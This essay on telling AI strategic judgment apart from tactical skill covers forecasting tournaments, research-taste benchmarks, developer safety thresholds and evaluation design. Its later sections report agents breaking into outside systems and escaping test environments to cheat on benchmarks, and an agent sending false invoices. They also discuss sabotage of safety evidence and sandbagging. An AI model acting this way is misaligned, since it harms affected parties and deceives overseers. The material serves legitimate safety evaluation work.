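An agent called Mona at a Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. If novelty brought in the early customers, an evaluator who stopped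 after the first few weeks could easily have mistaken curiosity about an AI café for lasting demand.

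## Forecasting and choosing research as tests of judgment

A café run by an agent can fail because of a lost order or a broken payment system, even if the agent's judgment is good. Some evaluators therefore test judgment alone, by asking the model to estimate the probability of an event or pick the better of two plans. These tests are also quick, so a model can make hundreds of judgments, whereas an agent running a shop may choose what to sell only twice a year.

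### How Metaculus scores forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of real events. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Nobody knew the answer when the forecasts were due, so a model couldn't have memorised it, which is an advantage over most benchmarks.

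To compare a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters, Metaculus looks at the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

$$H = 100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 50%. The bots gain 18 points if it happens and lose 22 if it doesn't, because they gave that second outcome only a 40% chance. The penalty is much larger for confident mistakes. A team that says 1% when the other says 10% loses 230 points if the event happens.

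The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each tournament. The last column converts this score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

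| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer result, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie ($p = 0.935$). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +6, so either team could still be somewhat better, but a gap as large as those in 2025 is very unlikely. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

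AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete individually. In late August 2026, with the summer contest still under way, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville (2026), who reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so this caution runs against his interest.

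The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions can be settled from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also says that nobody has explored whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but both points seem reasonable.

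### What a good forecast leaves out

Asking only for a probability still tests some execution, because a forecaster has to find the facts first. According to de Neufville, a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to, since people often rely on it when they have no time for a proper analysis.

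If he is right, the bots may have caught up partly by finding more facts rather than by weighing them better. Giving both teams the same file of evidence and no internet access would help separate these two skills.

The harness also supplies some of the judgment. In spring, the best bot that used only Metaculus' standard prompt came 18th of 173, behind bots with more elaborate software. Even the standard prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, so the model didn't have to work this out for itself. The advice is useful in a tournament where 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolve to "no".

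The larger gap between forecasting and strategy is that a forecaster answers questions somebody else wrote. If we asked the shop agent whether the wholesale price of DVD players would fall by June, it might give an excellent forecast. But its owner needed it to ask whether anybody in town wanted a DVD player, and a forecasting tournament can't show whether it would have thought to ask that.

Tournament questions also resolve within months, so they say little about the long-range planning that Barak, Edelman and Kosoy argued about.

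Finally, the forecaster doesn't have to choose an action, and the score doesn't depend on how the forecast is used. Suppose a batch of umbrellas earns the shop \$300 if the summer is wet and loses \$100 if it is dry. Ordering them pays on average whenever the chance of a wet summer is above 25%. If one forecaster says 90%, another says 60%, and the summer is wet, the first scores 41 points more, though the shop would have ordered umbrellas based on either forecast. If they instead say 30% and 20%, the first again scores 41 points more, but the shop would have ordered umbrellas and earned the \$300 only if it had followed the first forecast.

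De Neufville also says that decision-makers often don't know what to do with a single probability, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change its chances and how the alternatives compare. He hopes AI will help, since it can answer many follow-up questions cheaply. But answers about alternatives are hard to score. If the shop keeps selling DVD players, nobody learns whether a forecast of its profits from selling lamps was right.

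A poor forecasting record is stronger evidence of bad strategic judgment than a good record is of good judgment. An agent that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones will probably choose badly, but an agent that forecasts well may still never consider the right options.

### Wargame questions about the situation, the opponent and the plan

Some tests do require the model to choose an action. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote the 1,208 questions in *WGSR-Bench* from records of real wargames. Of these, 424 are about the situation, such as where the units are and who has the advantage, and 420 are about the opponent's attitude to risk and reward. The other 364 are about policy, meaning what to do next, including when to deceive the enemy.

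A player who loses a wargame may have misread the map, misjudged the enemy or chosen a bad plan. The final result doesn't show which, but separate questions can. On questions about the situation, people averaged 79.9 points and the best of four models, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. The model came fairly close to people in judging how units related to one another (71.3 against 80.1) but was far behind in analysing the situation as a whole (29.2 against 85.9).

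GLM-4V scored highest of the models on that last task, with 37.5%, although it came third overall. All four models' scores on the task are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so there were probably only about 24 questions. If so, GLM-4V got nine right and Doubao-v1 got seven, a gap too small to separate them, though both are clearly below the human average. These are old models, and they had to read the battlefield from images, so some of their mistakes may have come from misreading the images.

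The policy questions are closer to strategy than forecasts are, because the answer is a course of action. But many of the decisions are probably tactical in Clausewitz's sense, since they concern how a few dozen units should fight. After answering, the player also doesn't have to keep to the plan for another thousand moves or notice that it has stopped working.

### Choosing between research proposals

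Choosing a research project is a better example of choosing a direction. A bad choice can waste months, and the evidence that it was bad may come late. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers and had four of them score each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

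Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, the highest score of 19 models. The estimate for people is 77%, based on how often the scores of other researchers pointed the same way. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's result has a 95% interval of

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.10$$

or roughly 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs come from only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

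Fable 5 also had the highest score of many. If 19 people each flipped a coin for every pair, the highest score would average about 60%, so the headline result alone is hardly evidence of skill.

Two other findings suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length. Baig and colleagues report that it also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the remaining 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and these figures imply that it got only about four of those right.

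Four out of 18 is worse than guessing, plausibly because the models gave a lot of weight to the question that had prompted each proposal. Researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, and the models saw the same instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from models judging by the wrong standard rather than being unable to recognise good research.

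The lowest model score was about 41%. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so even that score is consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leading models on general tests of agents.

That counts against the view that judgment about direction simply follows general capability, though a test this small could miss a moderate difference between models.

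### Is agreement with experts a fair measure?

A model can disagree with the experts because it is wrong or because they are. Suppose that an expert picks the truly better proposal with probability $q$ and a model does so with probability $m$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$A = qm + (1-q)(1-m)$$

If two equally good experts agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would then score only 87% on the benchmark. Fable 5, which scored 60%, would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

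However, the experts' mistakes probably aren't independent. All ten worked in the same field, came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience. If they share some mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often than they are right, and a model that avoids those mistakes will lose points.

Each researcher also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

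Before the discussions, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues looked into why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, one had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. But in 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

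These last two kinds of disagreement closely match Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the right model or on the value of the outcomes. To make the benchmark more reliable, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a confident judgment and a large difference in scores, which presumably removed many of the deeply uncertain cases. The benchmark therefore mostly tests easier choices, and the 77% figure describes how well people make those choices rather than how well they choose research in general.

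Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on opinion. *TastyBench* measures how well models predict how quickly a paper will collect citations. Models did badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with the papers people published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This seems to reverse the usual expectation that AI is better at details than at direction.

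But predicting what a field will do next is different from judging what it should do. A topic that is popular one year is likely to be popular the next, so a model can predict it from current popularity alone. Similarly, a shop agent that perfectly predicted what other shops would stock, and copied them, would still fill its storeroom with DVD players if the other shops were making that mistake.

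*IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that the models hadn't found good ideas that people overlooked. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those experts could share the field's blind spots.

### Research with the target already chosen

Some research starts with the target already chosen. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes giving AI the safety work that consists of improving a number, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Anyone can check the result, so people can delegate such work even to AI they don't trust. They still have to decide which numbers matter and why, and some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

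An agent doing this kind of work can try a method, see whether the number improves and try something else, while a model judging two proposals gets one attempt and no results to learn from. A model with a low score on TASTE could therefore still be very useful once somebody has chosen the target.

Agents that can carry out research could also help check the experts' choices. An evaluator could have the same agents carry out both proposals in each TASTE pair. New experts could then read the results, without knowing which proposal the first group had preferred, and say which project taught them more. This check would still depend on opinion, but the new experts would be judging finished work rather than proposals.

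### Why good researchers can be poor strategists

If a future model chose research projects as well as the best human scientists, that would be moderate evidence of strategic judgment. But people often infer strategic judgment from skill at choosing projects too readily. For example, they ask a successful AI researcher whether a whole line of work will matter in ten years, or how companies will behave under pressure, and give the answer as much weight as one about the researcher's own experiments.

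The main reason to be careful about inferring strategic judgment from tactical skill is the difference in feedback. Someone who studies the inner workings of AI models can test an idea this week and drop it if it fails, so a few years of work correct a lot of bad intuitions. No experiment corrects a mistaken view about which research will matter once AI is far more capable, so a person can hold one for a whole career and still sound convincing. Some people who excel with quick feedback do much worse without it.

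The same may be true of AI, whose training also relies largely on quick, clear feedback.

Tactical skill and strategic judgment also require different knowledge. Knowing how to write efficient code helps a researcher finish a project but helps very little in judging whether the project is important. That judgment may depend on economics or politics, which research on AI models doesn't teach. A strategist needs enough technical knowledge to avoid being badly confused, or experts to ask, but doesn't have to know every recent paper.

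Groundbreaking research is better evidence of long-term strategic judgment than competent research, because it shows that a scientist can choose an ambitious goal and pursue it for years without much encouragement. The evidence is stronger when the scientist has done this more than once, since a single success could be luck. But a scientist can solve a hard problem and still be wrong about how much the solution will matter.

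## What safety thresholds require of strategic ability

Lists of dangerous capabilities included strategic ability before most of the tests described above existed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) has separate entries for long-horizon planning and political strategy.

Long-horizon planning, in their definition, means making plans with many interdependent steps, usually over a long time and in many domains. The plans must also work in novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error. This requirement brings the definition closer to strategic judgment because it excludes an agent that succeeds only by quickly testing many theories. But the definition doesn't require an agent to choose its own goal or ever abandon a plan.

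Political strategy is the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence among many parties. Shevlane and colleagues suggested high scores in forecasting competitions about global affairs or political negotiations as an example of evidence for it. AI came close to this in 2026, when the best bots tied with professional forecasters on Metaculus, though on a wider range of questions. The example now looks too easy, because predicting who will win a vote doesn't require the ability to win it.

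### Planning, forecasting and strategising in the EU's Code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list. It includes planning, forecasting and strategising among the model capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. These are three different abilities, and good results in forecasting on Metaculus or in planning for a fixed goal on HeroBench don't show that a model can choose a direction.

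Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, providers that sign the Code must identify the systemic risks the model may create. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must pay particular attention to four categories of risk, including cyber offence and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the testing requirement as using state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, suited both to likely misusers and to the model's expected use. Providers may show that they comply with the law in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the law since August 2026.

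Listing an ability does not set a threshold for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the Code and a Californian law, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for planning or strategy. Strategic ability matters there only as far as one of those harms requires it.

### How developers' thresholds have changed

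In 2024, Anthropic relied on task length to assess models' autonomy, testing them on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, it adopted a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it still placed Claude Opus 4.6 below that threshold, but found this increasingly hard to show and said its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

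Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to reach the current threshold for automated AI research. Either models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would fit two years' gains into one year, for an increase of $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold.

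Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. The April 2026 version also has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to escape notice and to recognise its own circumstances. For AI research, Google may use both tests and its own record of speeding up research as evidence.

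OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. The framework's threshold for AI self-improvement refers to a "superhuman research-scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such a system from one with narrow superhuman skills. This omission matters because a research scientist also decides which experiments are worth doing, which a test made of well-specified tasks doesn't measure.

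| Threshold | What the developer measures | What the result mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: autonomy test of 2024 | Success on tasks of two to eight expert hours | Task length |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Whether models could do all of the staff's work | Execution, tactical skill and choice of direction |
| Anthropic: doubling progress | The pace of progress and its likely cause | The combined result, whoever chose the direction |
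| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Access, reliance on the AI, and moderate ability to act alone and in secret | Mostly tactical skill and execution |
| Google: AI research | Research tests and the company's own speed | The combined result |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Ability to escape notice and recognise its circumstances | Mostly tactical skill |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | Comparison with a superhuman research scientist | Unclear without a criterion |

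Only Anthropic's replacement test clearly requires an AI to choose a direction. Whether the others should require it depends on the threat.

### When a person supplies the aim

In biological and chemical misuse, people have already chosen the goal. Anthropic has one threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, and another for AI that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts on a well-resourced team. The first requires hardly any strategic judgment from the AI, but the second may require some, because experts are valuable partly for knowing which lines of work are dead ends.

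Cyber misuse depends even more on tactical skill. Feedback often comes within seconds, so an agent can make many attempts and keep whatever works. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cyber capabilities and couldn't rule out the Critical level for a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs, but that was no reason to give it a lower cyber rating.

In a harmful manipulation campaign, a person can choose the audience and the message and have the AI persuade people one at a time. Political strategy, in Shevlane and colleagues' sense, becomes important if the AI runs the campaign itself.

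Good tactical skill can be enough for a dangerous rating, but an AI's strategic judgment could make misuse worse. Many people who want to do harm have bad plans, and an AI with good judgment could steer them away from plans that would fail. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that strategic advice adds no risk.

### Automated research without good direction

AI research is a harder case, since somebody has to decide what to try. The TASTE results suggest that models aren't yet good at this, and OpenAI has described people as still choosing which ideas to pursue. A simple model shows why research might speed up anyway. If researchers test $n$ ideas a month and a fraction $q$ of them work, then

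$$\text{successful ideas} = n \times q$$

Choosing ideas well matters more when experiments are scarce. Suppose a team tests 20 ideas a month and 5% of them work, so it finds one working idea a month on average. An AI chooses worse, and only 2% of its ideas work, but it can test 200 a month. It finds four, so progress is four times as fast. But if there is only enough computing power for 40 tests a month, the AI finds 0.8 on average, fewer than the team.

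Most of the real evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation with access to company data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

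If the index of progress consists mostly of well-defined tasks, a company could double its pace by making models better at those tasks without making the models better at choosing a direction. It would still be right to treat the doubling as dangerous, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones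 run out, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

A tenfold speed-up would be hard to get from faster coding alone. In the discussion of a July 2026 post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter points out that if half of researchers' time goes on other work, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double output. In general, if a share $b$ of the work gets no faster, the largest possible speed-up is

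$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{b}$$

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least nine-tenths of the work, probably including some decisions about what to try. This claim is weaker if bottlenecks aren't strict and people can make up for mediocre ideas by testing more of them.

The speed-up in labour may also be smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

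$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for research. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power doubles too, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power as its researchers got faster, and that counting this puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. But if the company bought the extra computing power because of AI, it is partly a matter of accounting which of them gets the credit.

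Anthropic has since decided that it has reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a November 10 filing bases this decision on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it has seen from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but neither gives much information about whether any model can direct research.

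### Sabotage and independent action

An AI could also do harm by sabotaging the work people trust it with. Anthropic's threshold for this risk covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about AI systems inside AI companies, where the systems could interfere with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety.

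This requires much less than the ability to outplan humanity. Falsifying one test result is a short task, even if people rely on the result for years. The AI also needn't have worked out what would follow, as in Christiano's example of tampering. Concealment is mostly tactical too, although deciding when to hold back and wait for a better opportunity takes some strategic judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly begins its case against this threat by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, not that they are poor long-range planners.

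Sustained independent action against human interests would require more. The AI would have to obtain money and computing power, keep operating for months while people tried to stop it, and abandon plans that weren't working. Much of its feedback would come late or from opponents trying to mislead it. benwr regards this ability as the main thing to watch, while Barak and Edelman expect that people with good AI tools would win. They disagree about how much judgment would be enough, and no test in simulated or real companies has settled that.

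The failed businesses of late 2026 are modest evidence that agents couldn't then support themselves honestly, at least within three days. They are weaker evidence about an agent willing to steal, since it doesn't need customers. An agent could also persuade a person with better judgment to make its plans, or operate as many copies, with only a few making the important decisions. An AI with helpers and plenty of access therefore needs less strategic judgment than one on its own.

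### Two ways to misread a result

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported similar incidents in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

The agents were only trying to get a better result on one test, and almost anyone who had to live with the consequences would consider a serious intrusion a terrible way to do that. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can cause real harm before they have strategic judgment, since the break-in didn't require a long-range plan. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, which may take many more steps and meet much more resistance. They also don't prove that these agents lacked strategic judgment, because the agents might have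 planned well in other circumstances.

The incident also started an argument about OpenAI's Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Both were discussing how serious the agents' technical abilities were, which is the right question for a cyber threshold.

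One mistake is to mistake tactical success for strategic ability. An evaluator who saw only the first Risk tournament could easily have reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was a far better strategist than its rivals, but its lead disappeared once a shared executor carried out all the models' plans. Acting on the first result alone might lead a developer to guard against long-range scheming while neglecting more immediate dangers. It might also lead people to trust the model too much. A company that sees a model play brilliantly or prove a famous conjecture may let it decide which safety research to fund, though nobody has tested it on such decisions.

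The opposite mistake is to treat a strategic failure as evidence of safety. Qwen 3.8 earned nothing in Bottleneck Labs' trial. An evaluator who looked only at revenue would have considered it harmless, even though 50 strangers had received false invoices.

This second mistake could affect official decisions. Anthropic recommends that developers argue strongly that their AI won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, and says the argument may at first rely heavily on what the AI can't do. That is reasonable if sabotage requires the missing ability. But a developer that pointed out that its agents had bankrupted the companies they ran would be citing a weakness that doesn't rule out sabotage.

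In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace the person choosing the projects may still help that person finish them several times as fast.

### One combined measure or separate ones

Measuring tactical skill and strategic judgment together is simple, and it fits the fact that harm depends on the whole system, including its harness and access. A combined measure is also harder for companies to dismiss. If regulators required a separate strategic score, a company could cite weakness in that one component and keep deploying a model that had already broken into other people's computers.

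Anthropic's doubling of progress is a combined measure of this kind, and its first months show that such measures can be disputed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, as Zinner reports it, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the required two. The estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, a range far wider than the 0.03 shortfall. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

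Combined measures also tend to show changes late. Anthropic says in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished when the trend appears. Separate measures might give earlier warning. If models can already carry out experiments quickly but choose them badly, a sudden improvement in their choices could accelerate research well before the overall trend shows it. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards.

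Averaging can also hide differences that matter for particular threats. Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 on tactical skill and 10 on strategic judgment, while another scores 50 on both. The first is probably more dangerous in the hands of a competent criminal, who can supply the judgment it lacks, so it calls for tighter limits on who can use it. The second might last longer on its own, which calls for closer monitoring of long runs. Both models average 50, so a developer that knew only the average couldn't tell which safeguard to choose.

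Separate measures of tactical skill and strategic judgment are easier to justify for choosing safeguards than for excusing a developer from having them. A low score on one component shouldn't override a dangerous result from the whole system, because a person, a better harness or a second AI can supply the missing ability. A high score on a component that would be dangerous if someone else used it should also count, even when the whole system produces a harmless result.

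### Reasons to doubt a low score

Using separate measures means running more tests, and each additional test is another chance to underestimate the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. But such omissions can have a large effect, as the differences between harnesses in RTSGAMEBENCH showed.

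Google notes that other people may put far more effort into getting dangerous abilities out of a model than the company puts into assessing the risk, so its tests have to allow for that. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. This exception is plausible for a model that stays inside the company, but less so for one that thousands of outside engineers can build tools around.

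A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the limitations of its August risk report, Anthropic says that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognised a test could fail it to avoid restrictions.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of strategic judgment. A model that deliberately lost a simulated business to have more freedom after release would be sacrificing its score to a long-range plan. Low scores would therefore be most misleading for models with the best judgment, if they also have a reason to hide it. A model with poor judgment is more likely to try its best and fail, but evaluators could not tell the two cases apart from the bank balance alone.

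## Criteria for measuring the two abilities separately

Evaluators can't identify strategic judgment from a final score alone, but they can design tests in which good judgment makes a visible difference. Eight criteria would help, and researchers have met each one at least partly in some study. The proposal to combine them into one standard and the rule for safety thresholds at the end are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

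### Vary the planner and the executor

An evaluator should test every planner with every executor. With a single shared executor, as in CivBench V, nobody can tell whether the planners would rank the same with another one. Suppose two planners and two executors produce these invented win rates against the same opponent:

| | Strong executor | Weak executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong planner** | 70% | 45% |
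| **Weak planner** | 60% | 40% |

Three numbers describe the table:

$$\text{planner effect} = \frac{(70-60)+(45-40)}{2} = 7.5$$

$$\text{executor effect} = \frac{(70-45)+(60-40)}{2} = 22.5$$

$$\text{interaction} = (70-60)-(45-40) = 5$$

Replacing the weak planner with the strong one adds 10 points when the executor is strong and 5 when it is weak, or 7.5 on average. Replacing the weak executor adds 22.5 on average. The interaction means that better planning is worth 5 points more with the executor that can make full use of it. (Some textbooks halve this number.)

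The planner accounts for only a quarter of the 30-point gap between the two complete systems (70% against 40%), and the executor accounts for the rest. An evaluator who tested only the complete systems might credit the whole gap to strategy.

Zambrano and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind with all nine pairings of three models. The table takes two of the models and shows the share of 158 hard web tasks that each pairing solved in at least one of five runs, using plans written as lists of subgoals:

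| | GPT-4.1-mini executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini plans** | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash plans** | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Gemini's plans were 1.9 points better than GPT-4.1-mini's for one executor and 5 points worse for the other, so neither model is the better planner for both. The interaction is 6.9 points, larger than the average effect of either planner or executor. But that is only about 11 tasks, and both models are small and old.

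The comparison also needs a useless plan as a placebo, because adding any plan changes the executor's input. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared a fixed plan with a sham one. On retail tasks, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points across four models.

The executor should also suit the kind of plan. In an experiment in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, models named one of four kinds of plan, and a fixed program sent the task to an executor built for that kind. This removed much of the execution problem, though models still didn't reliably choose the best kind of plan.

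The main weakness of this criterion is that a planner paired with another system's executor no longer has to judge its own abilities. Evaluators should therefore test the complete systems as well.

### How many games it takes

Suppose a planner truly wins 60% of its games and an evaluator wants to distinguish this from 50%. The number of games required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

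The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Playing 194 games of Civilization VI would cost between \$6,000 and \$44,000 at the prices Andrews and colleagues paid. They had only 23 usable games, split between two scenarios. Gemini never played the scenario that looked harder, in which two other models lost all four of their games.

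The invented two-by-two experiment needs even more games. Detecting the executor effect would take about 150 in total, the planner effect about 1,300 and the interaction nearly 12,000. With the strong executor, the evaluator needs about 350 games per planner to tell the two planners apart, compared with about 1,530 with the weak one.

Estimating each player's chances on every turn yields more information per game. In CivBench V, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating with full reports settled within 20 games. Qwen-3.5's rating was near 1550 after a few strong early games, well above the built-in rules, but fell to about 1425 after 50 or 60 games. So an evaluator who uses such estimates can still stop after too few games.

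Turn-by-turn estimates assume that a position that led to victory in past games is equally promising for a new player. CivBench V tested this by separating games with language models from games without them when training and testing the estimator. The estimator's accuracy at telling a future winner's position from a loser's fell only from 86.5% to 84.4%. A future model with a very unusual strategy might be harder to assess. The ratings also assume that a player's ability stays the same from game to game, which would be wrong for an agent that remembers earlier games.

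Using fixed-strength opponents is another way to reduce the resources an evaluation needs. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in eight board and card games against a ladder of conventional game programs. The program at the lowest level moves at random, and each higher level usually beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half its games at a level, not counting draws.

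In a tournament where every pair of models meets, 20 models need 190 match-ups and a newcomer needs 20 more. On the ladder, a newcomer faces at most six levels, however many models came before it. Each match-up has 32 games, or 64 where luck matters more. The models swap sides and face the same random events. Since the opponents don't change, evaluators can also compare this year's model with last year's.

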